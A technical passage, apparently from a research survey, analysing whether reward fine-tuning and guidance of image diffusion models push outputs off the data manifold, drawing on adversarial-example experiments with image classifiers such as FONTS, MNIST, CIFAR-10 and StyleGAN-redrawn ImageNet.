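Some generators have many blocked directions. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, denoises a compressed code of 16,384 numbers for a 512-by-512 picture, and a decoder network then turns the code into pixels. If training doesn't change the decoder, a picture can move in at most 16,384 of its 786,432 dimensions. This blocks 98% of them but still leaves hundreds for every dimension of the data manifold.

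The formula assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the update to each weight, which puts a positive diagonal matrix between $J$ and $J^\top$. A pattern with $J^\top u=0$ stays blocked, but the relative sizes of movements along other patterns change.

### One update for many prompts

Each training step averages over a batch of $N$ pictures, so the picture with index $i$ moves by

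$$\Delta x_i\ \approx\ \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J_iJ_j^{\top}g_j .$$

During training, each generated picture follows the reward gradients at all the other pictures as well as its own. Theorists worked this out for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against an evaluator that is learning to tell generated outputs from real data. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) treats the outputs as particles coupled by the matrices $J_iJ_j^\top$, known as the neural tangent kernel, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of output $i$ with respect to the generator's parameters. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) derives the same kind of interaction. The cleanest results in both papers are for infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays constant during training. In a real generator the kernel changes, so a pattern that it blocks at first may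 get through later.

The coupling favours exploits that work across prompts. Suppose, for simplicity, that every $J_iJ_j^\top$ is the same matrix, and split each gradient into a part $s$ common to all pictures and a part $w_j$ that is random and independent from picture to picture. Averaging over $N$ pictures leaves $s$ unchanged but shrinks the random part to about $1/\sqrt N$ of the length of a single $w_j$. If each $w_j$ is ten times as long as $s$, then after 6,400 pictures the average $w_j$ is about an eighth as long as $s$. An adversarial pattern computed for a single photograph, like the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, would mostly cancel out.

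Exploits shared across pictures can lie on or off the manifold. Off the manifold, the undetermined part of a linear evaluator's weights is the same at every picture, and Melamed and colleagues proved for small networks that one perpendicular move can work for many inputs. On the manifold, strong colours may raise the score for foxes and churches alike. The argument predicts that a generator's exploits will look similar from prompt to prompt, but this is hard to use as a test because both explanations allow it.

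### An illustration with two directions

The numbers in this example are invented. A "picture" has two coordinates. The data vary along $x_{\text{on}}$ with variance 1, and barely vary along $x_{\text{off}}$, where their standard deviation is 0.01. The evaluator's score is

$$r(x)=x_{\text{on}}+10\,x_{\text{off}},$$

so it is ten times as steep off the data as along them. The base model is linear and reproduces the data exactly: it draws two independent standard normal numbers and outputs $x=(z_1,\ 0.01\,z_2)$.

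An attacker who changes the picture directly follows the reward gradient, $(1,10)$, and moves ten units off the data for each unit along them.

Now suppose we keep the generator fixed and adjust only its input noise. The chain rule gives $\partial r/\partial z=(1,\ 0.1)$, because the generator shrinks $z_2$ by a factor of 100. Generating a picture from the adjusted noise shrinks that coordinate by the same factor again, so the picture moves in proportion to $(1,\ 0.001)$. In general, if $x=Wz$, the noise step moves the picture in proportion to $WW^\top g$, where $WW^\top$ is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the generator's outputs.

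Fine-tuning gives a very different result. Suppose training can add a constant $b$ to every output, so $x=(z_1+b_1,\ 0.01\,z_2+b_2)$. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $(1,10)$, so every picture moves ten units off the data for each unit it moves along the data, as in the direct attack.

| What changes | Movement of the picture is proportional to | Units off the data per unit along them | Share of the score gain from the off-data direction |
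|---|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | $g$ | 10 | 99% |
| The input noise of a fixed generator | $\Sigma g$ | 0.001 | 1% |
| The whole distribution, to the exact optimum under a KL penalty | $\Sigma g$ | 0.001 | 1% |
| A free constant added to the generator's outputs | $g$ | 10 | 99% |

The base model almost never generates pictures off the data manifold, but this doesn't protect it during fine-tuning, because its small off-manifold spread depends on the values of its weights, which training changes. Training the matrix $W$ as well as $b$ gives no extra protection, since the Jacobian product for a picture made from noise $z$ is then $(1+\lVert z\rVert^2)$ times the identity matrix, which scales all directions equally.

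Real image networks fall between these cases. The last layer of a convolutional network typically adds one constant to each colour channel and applies the same small filters everywhere, so it can tint a picture or cover it with a repeating texture, but it can't write an arbitrary pattern pixel by pixel. If generators do leave the manifold, repeating textures are a likely way.

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a related diagnosis of Diffusion-DPO, which trains a generator directly on people's choices between pictures, without a reward model. Its loss measures prediction errors with Euclidean distance, which gives directions off the data manifold the same weight as directions along it. Diffusion-DPO and the variants compared with it that use the same kind of distance all moved probability towards the preferred region, but they also produced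 many samples off the manifold.

### Why a KL penalty suppresses movement off the data

The tilted distribution is easy to calculate in this setting. For a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ and a Gaussian base model with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the exponent of its density is

$$\frac{g\cdot x}{\alpha}-\frac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

and completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian, with the same covariance and with mean $\mu+\Sigma g/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the mean moves by one unit along the data and by 0.001 off them. Adjusting the noise gives the same direction, but with a linear score nothing tells the optimizer to stop.

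Shifting a Gaussian's mean by $m$ in a direction where its standard deviation is $\sigma$ gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Moving one unit along the data therefore adds 0.5 nats, while moving one unit off the data adds 5,000. The off-data move raises the score by ten points, which outweighs the penalty only if $\alpha$ is below 0.002. The optimum doesn't reach a full unit off the data until $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.001, and by then the mean would have moved 1,000 standard deviations along the data. So under an exactly enforced KL penalty, the generator would exaggerate an ordinary trait to absurdity long before it moved visibly off the data.

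High codimension complicates this. Suppose there are 10,000 off-data directions instead of one, each with slope 10 and standard deviation 0.01. With $\alpha=1$, the shifts combine to a movement of only 0.1 off the data, but they add 100 points to the score, while the movement along the data adds one. The base model's pictures already lie about one unit from the plane of the data, because 10,000 tiny deviations add up, and the shift raises that distance to about 1.005. A test of distance from the manifold would probably miss the shift, even though it produces nearly all the gain.

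There is a limit on how common this case can be. The score gain from tilting is $g^\top\Sigma g/\alpha$, where $g^\top\Sigma g$ is the variance of the score among the base model's ordinary outputs. If 99% of the gain came from faint off-data patterns, 99% of that variance would too, and the evaluator's ranking of ordinary pictures would look almost random to a person. If an evaluator predicts people's choices reasonably well, a good part of its score variance must come from things people can see, and those things supply the same share of the gain under the tilted distribution. This favours the on-manifold explanation, but only if the generator reaches the tilted distribution and the score is close to linear.

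Uehara and colleagues show that the penalty can be applied at each denoising step instead of to the finished picture. The denoising process that maximizes the average reward minus the sum of the per-step KL penalties produces exactly the tilted distribution, provided that the optimization can also change the distribution of the starting noise. The sum of these penalties is the KL divergence between whole sampling paths. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that this is an upper bound on the divergence between the final distributions.

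Training starts at the base model, not at this optimum. The KL divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and the first step with the free constant $b$ is the same as it would be without a penalty. That step moves ten units off the data for each unit along them. With tiny steps, the off-data coordinate settles at its small final value about 10,000 times faster than the other coordinate reaches its own, so the early drift hardly matters. But if the step size exceeds $0.0002/\alpha$, plain gradient ascent overshoots in the off-data direction by more each time and never settles. Plain reward-gradient training has no penalty, and Uehara and colleagues class it among the methods that don't constrain the generator to stay close to the base model.

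### Guidance that leaves the data and guidance that stays

In the example, backpropagating through the fixed generator removed the off-data part of the gradient. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2024) proves a similar result for diffusion models under guidance, which adds a term to each denoising step and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper assumes that the data lie in a $d$-dimensional linear subspace of a $D$-dimensional space, so $x=Au$ for a matrix $A$ with orthonormal columns.

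Naive guidance adds the reward gradient, evaluated at the noisy picture, to every step. Guo and colleagues consider the worst case for it, a linear reward whose gradient $g$ is perpendicular to the subspace. The diffusion model pulls the perpendicular part of the picture back towards zero with a strength of about $1/h$, where $h$ is the variance of the remaining noise, while the guidance keeps pushing outwards. If the guidance strength always exceeds $b_0$, the average output ends up at

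$$\mathbb{E}[x]=C\,g,\qquad C>e^{-5/2}\,b_0\approx 0.08\,b_0 .$$

This result depends on the noise schedule used in the proof, $h(t)=1-e^{-\sqrt t}$. With the simpler schedule $h(t)=1-e^{-t}$, the pull grows so strong near the end that the same integral is zero, and the sampler returns to the subspace. So an ideal sampler might undo even naive guidance. Real samplers take a limited number of steps and use an approximate network, so some of the push may remain.

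Their alternative, look-ahead guidance, applies the reward to the model's best guess at the finished picture, $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$, and differentiates with respect to the noisy picture $x_t$:

$$G(x_t)=-\beta(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(y-g^\top\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big)^2 ,$$

where $y$ is a target reward and $\beta(t)$ sets the strength. This guidance always lies in the data subspace, for any reward direction $g$ and any distribution of data within the subspace. The reason is that the best guess depends only on the part of $x_t$ inside the subspace. Moving $x_t$ perpendicular to the subspace leaves the guess unchanged, so the gradient has no perpendicular component.

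*How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) extends this to smooth curved manifolds. It uses the flow map, the function that takes a partly denoised image directly to the finished one, and proves that backpropagating a reward gradient through this map removes every component perpendicular to the manifold. It adds that an exact manifold is an idealization, so for real images the map should shrink those components without removing them completely.

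The amount of shrinking changes during sampling. When the data are Gaussian, look-ahead guidance multiplies the reward gradient in each direction by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-h)\,\sigma^2+h},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data in that direction. In the two-direction example, when $h=0.1$ the factor is 1 along the data and about 0.001 off them, so a gradient of $(1,10)$ becomes a push of $(1,\ 0.01)$. When $h$ has fallen to 0.0001, the off-data factor is 0.5 and the push is $(1,5)$. The filter thus fails at the noise level where the data's own small spread off the plane becomes visible. *ManifoldGD* (2026) points out that this is also when it matters most, because the distribution has become so narrow that a small perpendicular push greatly reduces a picture's likelihood. In the Gaussian case the model's own denoising makes up for this, and Guo and colleagues show that the mean of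 the finished pictures moves in proportion to $\Sigma g$, as it does in the tilted distribution.

They checked the theory on synthetic data from a subspace of dimension $d=16$ in a space of dimension $D=64$, training a network with 14.8 million weights on 65,536 points. Before any guidance, the component of each sample outside the subspace was on average 0.039 times as long as the component inside. The reward depended mostly on directions outside the subspace, with an off-to-on ratio of 9. Naive guidance moved samples much farther from the subspace than look-ahead guidance did.

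When Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on its own guided samples, the off-subspace error grew with both kinds of guidance, though much more with the naive kind. They proved that the samples stay in the subspace, but only for a linear network in which fine-tuning changes just the constant term, which is an average of pictures already in the subspace. The nonlinear network's samples drifted out of the subspace even though its reward gradients came through the filter. The experiment is small, but it is directly relevant to reward-gradient training, which also changes weights. The look-ahead guarantee covers a gradient taken with respect to the noisy picture through a fixed network, so it doesn't carry over to a gradient with respect to the weights.

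In another test, with data drawn uniformly from a ball in 64 dimensions, samples from look-ahead guidance strayed less from the ball than samples from naive guidance at the same reward. A solid ball has the same dimension as the space around it, so this tests whether samples leave the data's support, not whether they leave a thin manifold.

The same theory also describes how a generator might go wrong without leaving the subspace. With guidance alone, the mean of the samples converges to the maximum of

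$$f(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\bar\mu)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar\mu)$$

within the subspace, where $f$ is the reward, $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data, and $\lambda$ can't go below a limit set by the curvature of $f$. This is the cost that a KL penalty puts on moving a Gaussian's mean. Repeated fine-tuning removes it, and the mean then converges to the maximum of $f$ over the whole subspace. Guo and colleagues take $f$ to be the true objective, so for them this is a success. With a learned evaluator in place of $f$, the generator would head for whatever point in the subspace the evaluator rates highest, which could be far from any rated example.

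Guo and colleagues also applied look-ahead guidance to Stable Diffusion, with a reward made from an image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. As the reward rose, the images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylized pictures. This looks more like movement along the manifold than off it, although they didn't measure distance from the manifold.

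### What grows with the target reward

A bound that separates the two kinds of error comes from Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*. Their generator doesn't follow a reward gradient. They fit an evaluator to $n_2$ rated examples, use it to score $n_1$ unrated ones, and train a diffusion model to produce examples with a requested score $a$. The data again lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. The true reward $r^*$ is linear within the subspace, and a penalty $h^*$ grows with distance from it. The shortfall between the requested reward and the average true reward satisfies

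$$a-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[r^*(x)]\ \le\ \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{a}\big)}\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{d\log n_2}{n_2}}\right)}_{\text{reward estimation}}+\underbrace{\Big|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[r^*_{\parallel}]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[r^*_{\parallel}]\Big|}_{\text{on-support error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[h^*(x_\perp)]}_{\text{off-support error}} .$$

Here $P_a$ is the distribution the generator should produce for target $a$, $\hat P_a$ is the distribution it actually produces, and $r^*_\parallel$ is the part of the true reward that depends on position within the subspace. The trace compares the spread of the requested pictures, $\Sigma_a$, with the spread of the rated pictures, $\hat\Sigma$. It is large when the requested pictures go beyond those people have rated.

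| Term | Where the error comes from | Growth with the target $a$ | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward estimation | The evaluator is wrong within the subspace | Roughly in proportion to $a$ for large targets | More ratings, as $1/\sqrt{n_2}$ |
| On-support error | The generator misses the intended distribution within the subspace | In proportion to $a$ up to $a=d$, then as $a^2$ | More unrated examples, as $n_1^{-1/6}$ |
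| Off-support error | The generator leaves the subspace | Bound on the distance grows roughly in proportion to $a$ for large targets; the loss depends on $h^*$ | More unrated examples |

The growth rates for the on-support error assume that the covariance of the data is known. Halving the reward-estimation term takes about four times as many ratings, and halving the on-support term takes 64 times as many unrated examples. These are upper bounds, so they can't show which error is largest in practice.

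The reward-estimation term corresponds to on-manifold exploitation. The off-support term corresponds less closely to off-manifold exploitation, because the evaluator does not contribute to it. Yuan and colleagues fit their evaluator by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Since every rated example lies in the subspace, the fitted weights do too, and the evaluator has no slope in the perpendicular directions. The generator leaves the subspace only because it has learned the subspace imperfectly and stops denoising slightly early. Their model lacks the leftover slopes that Melamed and colleagues found in neural networks, which could draw a generator off the data.

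In a simulation with $d=16$ and $D=64$, the average true reward rose almost in line with the target, then fell at higher targets. The samples' distance from the subspace and the shift in their distribution both increased at high targets, so the simulation doesn't separate these two possible causes of the fall.

Yuan and colleagues also tested images, using a true reward they could compute exactly: the output of an image classifier with a random last layer. They fitted a second network to noisy versions of this reward on CIFAR-10 photographs, then steered Stable Diffusion with the fitted network's gradient, making 100 pictures for the prompt "A nice photo" at each setting. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened its gap from the true one. The true reward seemed to be higher for vivid, colourful scenes, and as the target rose the pictures became more colourful and then deteriorated.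 This would be expected if the generator moved along the manifold and exaggerated a feature that does raise the true reward. Part of the gap may instead arise because the fitted network was trained on tiny photographs and then used to score the output of a much larger model.

### Where flat, Gaussian data mislead

On a curved manifold, a straight step that starts along the data ends off the manifold. If the manifold is a sphere of radius $R$, a step of length $\ell$ that starts tangent to it ends about $\ell^2/2R$ outside. With a radius of 10, a step of length 1 ends 0.05 outside, which is five standard deviations in the two-direction example, and a step of length 5 ends about 1.2 outside. A generator could therefore leave the manifold by pushing an ordinary trait too far in a straight line, even if the evaluator's score had no slope in directions off the manifold. The cause would still be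 an error in how far it moved along the data.

Look-ahead guidance also becomes inexact. The exact tilt depends on the average of $e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}$ over all the finished images that a noisy image could turn into. The look-ahead method replaces this with the reward of the average finished image. The gradient is the same for a linear reward and Gaussian data. For real images, the average of several possible images is a blur, which the reward model may score quite differently from any one of them. Uehara and colleagues warn that the error can be significant and that drawing more samples doesn't reduce it. This error is one reason practical samplers miss the tilted distribution.

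A more basic limitation of the KL penalty is that it measures distance from the base model, not from the data, so how well it limits movement off the manifold depends on how accurate the base model's density is. In the two-direction example, if the base model wrongly spreads its outputs off the data with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the penalty for moving one unit off the data falls from 5,000 nats to 200, and the tilted distribution moves 25 times as far in that direction. Such errors occur in the network that Guo and colleagues trained. Its training data had no spread outside the subspace, so a model that matched the data exactly would make the penalty for leaving the subspace infinite. The network's samples did leave it, by about 0.02 in each perpendicular direction if the reported ratio is spread evenly, which lowers the penalty to roughly 1,000 nats for a move of one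 unit.

The Gaussian model may also greatly overstate the KL penalty on distant outputs. Its penalty grows with the square of the distance, but a real generator might produce a glitched picture, full of speckle, once in a million attempts. Restricting the generator to its glitches would then add a KL penalty of only $\ln 10^6$, or about 14 nats. With $\alpha=1$, an evaluator that overrated the glitches by more than about 14 points would make them the most common output of the tilted distribution, even with the KL penalty working as designed.

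## Attack experiments on image classifiers

Researchers first used image classifiers to test whether a network's exploitable errors lie on or off the data manifold, mostly between 2018 and 2022. These experiments don't involve reward-gradient training. Instead, an attacker looks for an image that the classifier mislabels, and the experimenter checks whether that image has left the data manifold. The networks and images were small by current standards, but the experimenter can construct a dataset whose manifold is known exactly, which is an advantage over working with photographs or reward models.

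### A dataset with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built such a dataset, FONTS, in 2018. A program takes the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates them, and draws them at 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers determine the transformation, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The drawing program is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate gradients from the pixels to the six numbers.

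Stutz and colleagues also used three real datasets: handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), which the classifier had to label male or female. Nobody knows the manifolds of these datasets, so they approximated them by training a VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code, here ten numbers, and a decoder that turns the code back into a realistic image.

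The pixel attack changes the image directly, by at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It takes up to 40 gradient steps from each of five random starting points and stops as soon as the label changes. The latent attack instead changes the image's code, by at most 0.3 per entry. Each decoder had learned only one class, so a latent attack on a 5 should produce another 5.

### Where ordinary attacks end up

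To measure how far an attacked image $\tilde x$ had left the manifold, Stutz and colleagues looked for its projection, the nearest image on the manifold. On FONTS they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched over the transformations $z$ that the drawing program, $\mathrm{dec}$, can apply:

$$\pi(\tilde x)=\mathrm{dec}(\tilde z),\qquad \tilde z=\arg\min_{z}\,\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\tilde x\|_2 .$$

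The distance from the attacked image $\tilde x$ to the manifold is $\|\tilde x-\pi(\tilde x)\|_2$, where $\pi(\tilde x)$ is the image's projection onto the manifold. On EMNIST, the manifold is approximated by the subspace spanned by the differences between the original image and the attacked image's 50 nearest neighbours, and the projection is computed by least squares.

On FONTS, projecting an attacked image onto the manifold almost always returned the original image. The attacked image's distance to the manifold therefore equalled the length of the attack pattern, which means the pattern pointed almost straight off the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST, where images from the latent attack lay closer to the manifold than those from the pixel attack. The pixel attack's patterns looked like random noise, while the latent attack made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the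 collar of a pullover. Latent attacks were much harder to find and usually changed the pixels more.

However, a random pattern would also point almost straight off the manifold. On average, only 6/784 of its squared length would lie along the FONTS surface and 50/784 along the EMNIST subspace, so its distance from the manifold would be over 99% and about 97% of its length, respectively. The experiment shows that the attack had no strong preference for directions along the data, but not that its component along the data was negligible. If that component were a tenth as long as the whole pattern, the distance would still be 99.5% of the pattern's length. Such a component would matter little to an attacker, who uses the whole pattern, but it could matter a lot to a generator that suppresses most of the rest.

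Stutz and colleagues also explain why the gradient should point off the manifold. A well-trained classifier has almost no loss on any ordinary image, so its loss is nearly constant along the manifold, and a function that is constant along a surface has a gradient perpendicular to that surface. This argument doesn't work for a reward model, whose score must vary along the manifold to rank ordinary images. Its gradient therefore normally has a component along the manifold, and the classifier experiments may overstate how directly a reward gradient points off it.

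Some recent defences rely on the same geometry. In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on normal images. They built it into adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a classifier trains on attacked images. The autoencoder pulled attacked images closer to normal ones, and the classifiers resisted attacks better than those from earlier methods. We would expect this if much of an attack's effect came from its off-manifold part.

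### On-manifold errors and the amount of data

Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error fell and the latent attack succeeded less often. These two rates were closely linked on FONTS and EMNIST. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to latent attacks that didn't resemble the classifier's real mistakes closely enough. The pixel attack's success rate hardly changed as the training set grew, and for fully connected networks it stayed close to 100%.

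They conclude that an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalization error, an image that the dataset could have contained and that the classifier gets wrong. The attack searches for these errors, as Gilmer and colleagues did on the spheres, while a random test would find them only by luck. The pattern also held for another attack method, a different limit on the size of the change, and larger networks. It was less clear for attacks designed against a different network. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these sometimes succeeded 10% of the time or less, while direct attacks had succeeded 80% of the time or more.

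Adversarial training showed the same division. On FONTS, training on latent attacks improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when training images were few. With training on pixel attacks, the classifier needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

For a reward model, these results suggest that more ratings of ordinary pictures should make on-manifold exploits rarer but do little about off-manifold ones. This would be harder to check than it is for a classifier. When Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN for all classes together, the latent attack sometimes turned an image into a real member of another class, even after they cut the budget to 0.1, and training on these images slightly reduced accuracy. A reward model has no classes to hold fixed, so a latent search for high scores can return pictures that really are better, and only people can tell these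 from exploits.

### Are on-manifold attacks stronger?

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. They therefore dispute the view that attacks succeed mainly by leaving the manifold. Like Stutz and colleagues, they attack either an image's pixels or its latent code in a generative model.

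The ImageNet figures come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020). Lin and colleagues selected 76,680 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes and trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on most of them. They then replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could make, so every image in the resulting dataset lies exactly on a known manifold.

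The table gives each classifier's accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Both attacks take repeated gradient steps.

| Images | Classifier trained on | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Ordinary images | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| | Pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| | Latent attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| | Both attacks | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
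| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | Pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| | Latent attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| | Both attacks | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet, redrawn by StyleGAN | Ordinary images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| | Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| | Both attacks | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

For the latent-trained ImageNet classifier under pixel attack, Xiao and colleagues report 0.03%, but Lin and colleagues give that figure for a different version of the training. The table uses the figure for the matching version, 0.25%, rounded to 0.3%.

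Against classifiers with ordinary training, the latent attack was slightly stronger than the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and weaker on MNIST. Both attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero on the redrawn ImageNet images, so that comparison is uninformative. CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, gives better evidence that the latent attack is stronger, with 0.3% accuracy under the latent attack and 7.3% under the pixel attack.

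Against classifiers trained on pixel attacks, the latent attack was much stronger than the pixel attack on every dataset. But these classifiers had already been trained to resist the pixel attack. Classifiers trained on latent attacks showed the reverse, with a pixel attack reducing their accuracy to 3.2% or less. The two kinds of error seem to be largely separate, so that removing one leaves the other in place. Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend training on both attacks.

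The attack budgets also make it hard to say which attack is stronger. On MNIST, the pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and the latent attack could change each entry of the code by up to 1. The limits were 8/255 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 0.02 on the redrawn ImageNet images. Pixel and code units aren't comparable, so a larger latent budget would have made the latent attack look stronger. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets based on image quality. They kept the CIFAR-10 budget small because larger changes to the code blurred the images, and blurred images are arguably off the manifold. Their accuracy table also omits images that the model rebuilt without any attack, so some of the errors may come from the rebuilding.

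### The same budget in different directions

Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues avoids the problem of unequal budgets. They ranked the directions in pixel space by how much CIFAR-10 images vary along them, then limited a pixel attack to the most or the least variable directions, with the same limit on its Euclidean length. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 12% under the attack along the 500 most variable directions, 22% along the 500 least variable, and 5.3% with all 3,072 directions available. So a change of a given length did more damage in directions where the data vary a lot.

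This can be true even if Stutz and colleagues are right that attacks leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. The 500 most variable directions span a large flat subspace, whereas the manifold around any one photograph is curved and probably has only a few dozen dimensions. A soft blotch of colour across a photograph could lie within that subspace and still not appear in any ordinary photograph.

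The result for adversarially trained classifiers is unclear. Xiao and colleagues report 58.74% accuracy against attacks along the 1,000 "bottom" (off-manifold) directions and 66.43% against attacks along the 1,000 "top" (on-manifold) directions. As labelled, these figures make the off-manifold attack stronger, but they describe on-manifold attacks as stronger in their heading. They may have swapped the two labels, since the opposite order would fit both their heading and their theory.

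But neither order fits the third figure from the same experiment, this classifier's 73.22% accuracy under an attack that could use every direction. An attack limited to some directions can't beat the best attack that uses all of them within the same budget, so 73.22% should be the lowest of the three figures. The attacks may have had different budgets, or the search over all directions may have been too short. As they stand, the figures don't support either side, and anyone citing them should check the version published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025.

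Their theory agrees with Stutz and colleagues about where an ordinary attack goes. It models the images as Gaussian, with variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$. Adversarial training then fits a Gaussian with the same mean and larger variances, and the variances grow by the factor

$$\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{adv}}}{\lambda_i}=\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}},$$

where $L$ is larger for a smaller attack budget. A direction with $L\lambda_i=100$ gains about 2% in variance, while one with $L\lambda_i=1$ grows 2.6 times. Training on ordinary attacks therefore works mainly on the directions in which the data hardly vary, and leaves the classifier open to attacks along the data. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks that they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theory partly assumes its result, because its loss measures how improbable an image is. An attacker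 who raises that loss will naturally look for improbable images.

### Searching a generator for misclassified images

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement that an attack start from a real image. They call an image an unrestricted adversarial example if people would give it one label and the classifier gives it another. This is close to the definition of an exploit for a reward model, since both compare the model with people's judgement and neither limits how far the image may be from a starting image.

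Their generator $g(z,y)$ takes a noise vector $z$ of length $m$ and a label $y$, and draws an image of that class. It comes with its own classifier, $c$. To find an image of class $y_s$ that the target classifier $f$ labels $y_t$, they start from random noise $z^0$ and minimize

$$-\log f\big(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}-\lambda_2\log c\big(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\big).$$

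The first part of the search objective rewards images that fool the target classifier. The middle part keeps the noise near its starting point, so that the search doesn't return the same image every time, and the last part requires the second classifier to assign the image to the intended class. Song and colleagues then showed each image to five people and took the majority label. As a check, majority votes on real MNIST digits matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

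| Target classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of pixel attack | Success of latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with a weaker guarantee against pixel attacks | 95.8% | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, with a stronger guarantee | 98.2% | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), adversarially trained | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
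| CelebA faces, adversarially trained | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The guarantees are mathematical proofs that no pixel attack with a limit of 0.1 can succeed on more than the stated share of images. The latent search doesn't break them, because it doesn't stay within that limit. For the two networks with guarantees, the test used only images that the network didn't classify as the intended digit, so the success rate is the share that people still read as that digit. For images meant to be a 1, that share was only 48.3% for one network and 57.3% for the other. For many of the images that people didn't read as a 1, the generator may have drawn a bad 1 and the classifier may have been right.

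When Song and colleagues paired each image from the latent search with a real MNIST image and asked people which was synthetic, people chose correctly 76.8% of the time for one network and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Images from pixel attacks large enough to succeed about as often were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%. So the latent search stayed nearer the manifold than the pixel attack, but not exactly on it. Song and colleagues attribute both kinds of attack to covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs come from a different distribution than its training data.

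They also let the search add a small pixel pattern to each generated image, so it could move somewhat outside the generator's range. The success rate rose to 91.6% on SVHN, fell to 86.7% on CelebA and stayed at about 85% on MNIST. The extra freedom helped little here, but the target classifiers had been trained to resist this kind of pattern, so a reward model without such training might respond differently.

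Song and colleagues took the MNIST images that fooled the adversarially trained network and that people had confirmed, and tested them on five other classifiers, which classified 77.1% to 95.1% of them correctly. By contrast, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that ordinary attacks fail on other networks because they drift off the manifold into artifacts specific to one network. Its method suppresses the off-manifold part of the attack with simple operations such as resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels. If off-manifold exploits transfer less, a held-out judge should detect them more reliably. But the judge might also detect many on-manifold exploits, as the other MNIST classifiers did, so its disagreement with the reward model wouldn't show which kind had occurred.

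### Detecting images that have left the data

If attacked images are off the manifold, a detector could flag them as improbable. Xiao and colleagues describe PixelDefend, a 2017 method that used a generative model to show that adversarial examples fall in low-probability regions of the data distribution. Other detectors use local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many dimensions the data around an input have, or Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from normal data relative to the data's spread in each direction. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still lists both among existing methods for classifiers trained on CIFAR and ImageNet. It reports that its own method matches or beats such baselines in simpler settings, such as one-step attacks on CIFAR-10.

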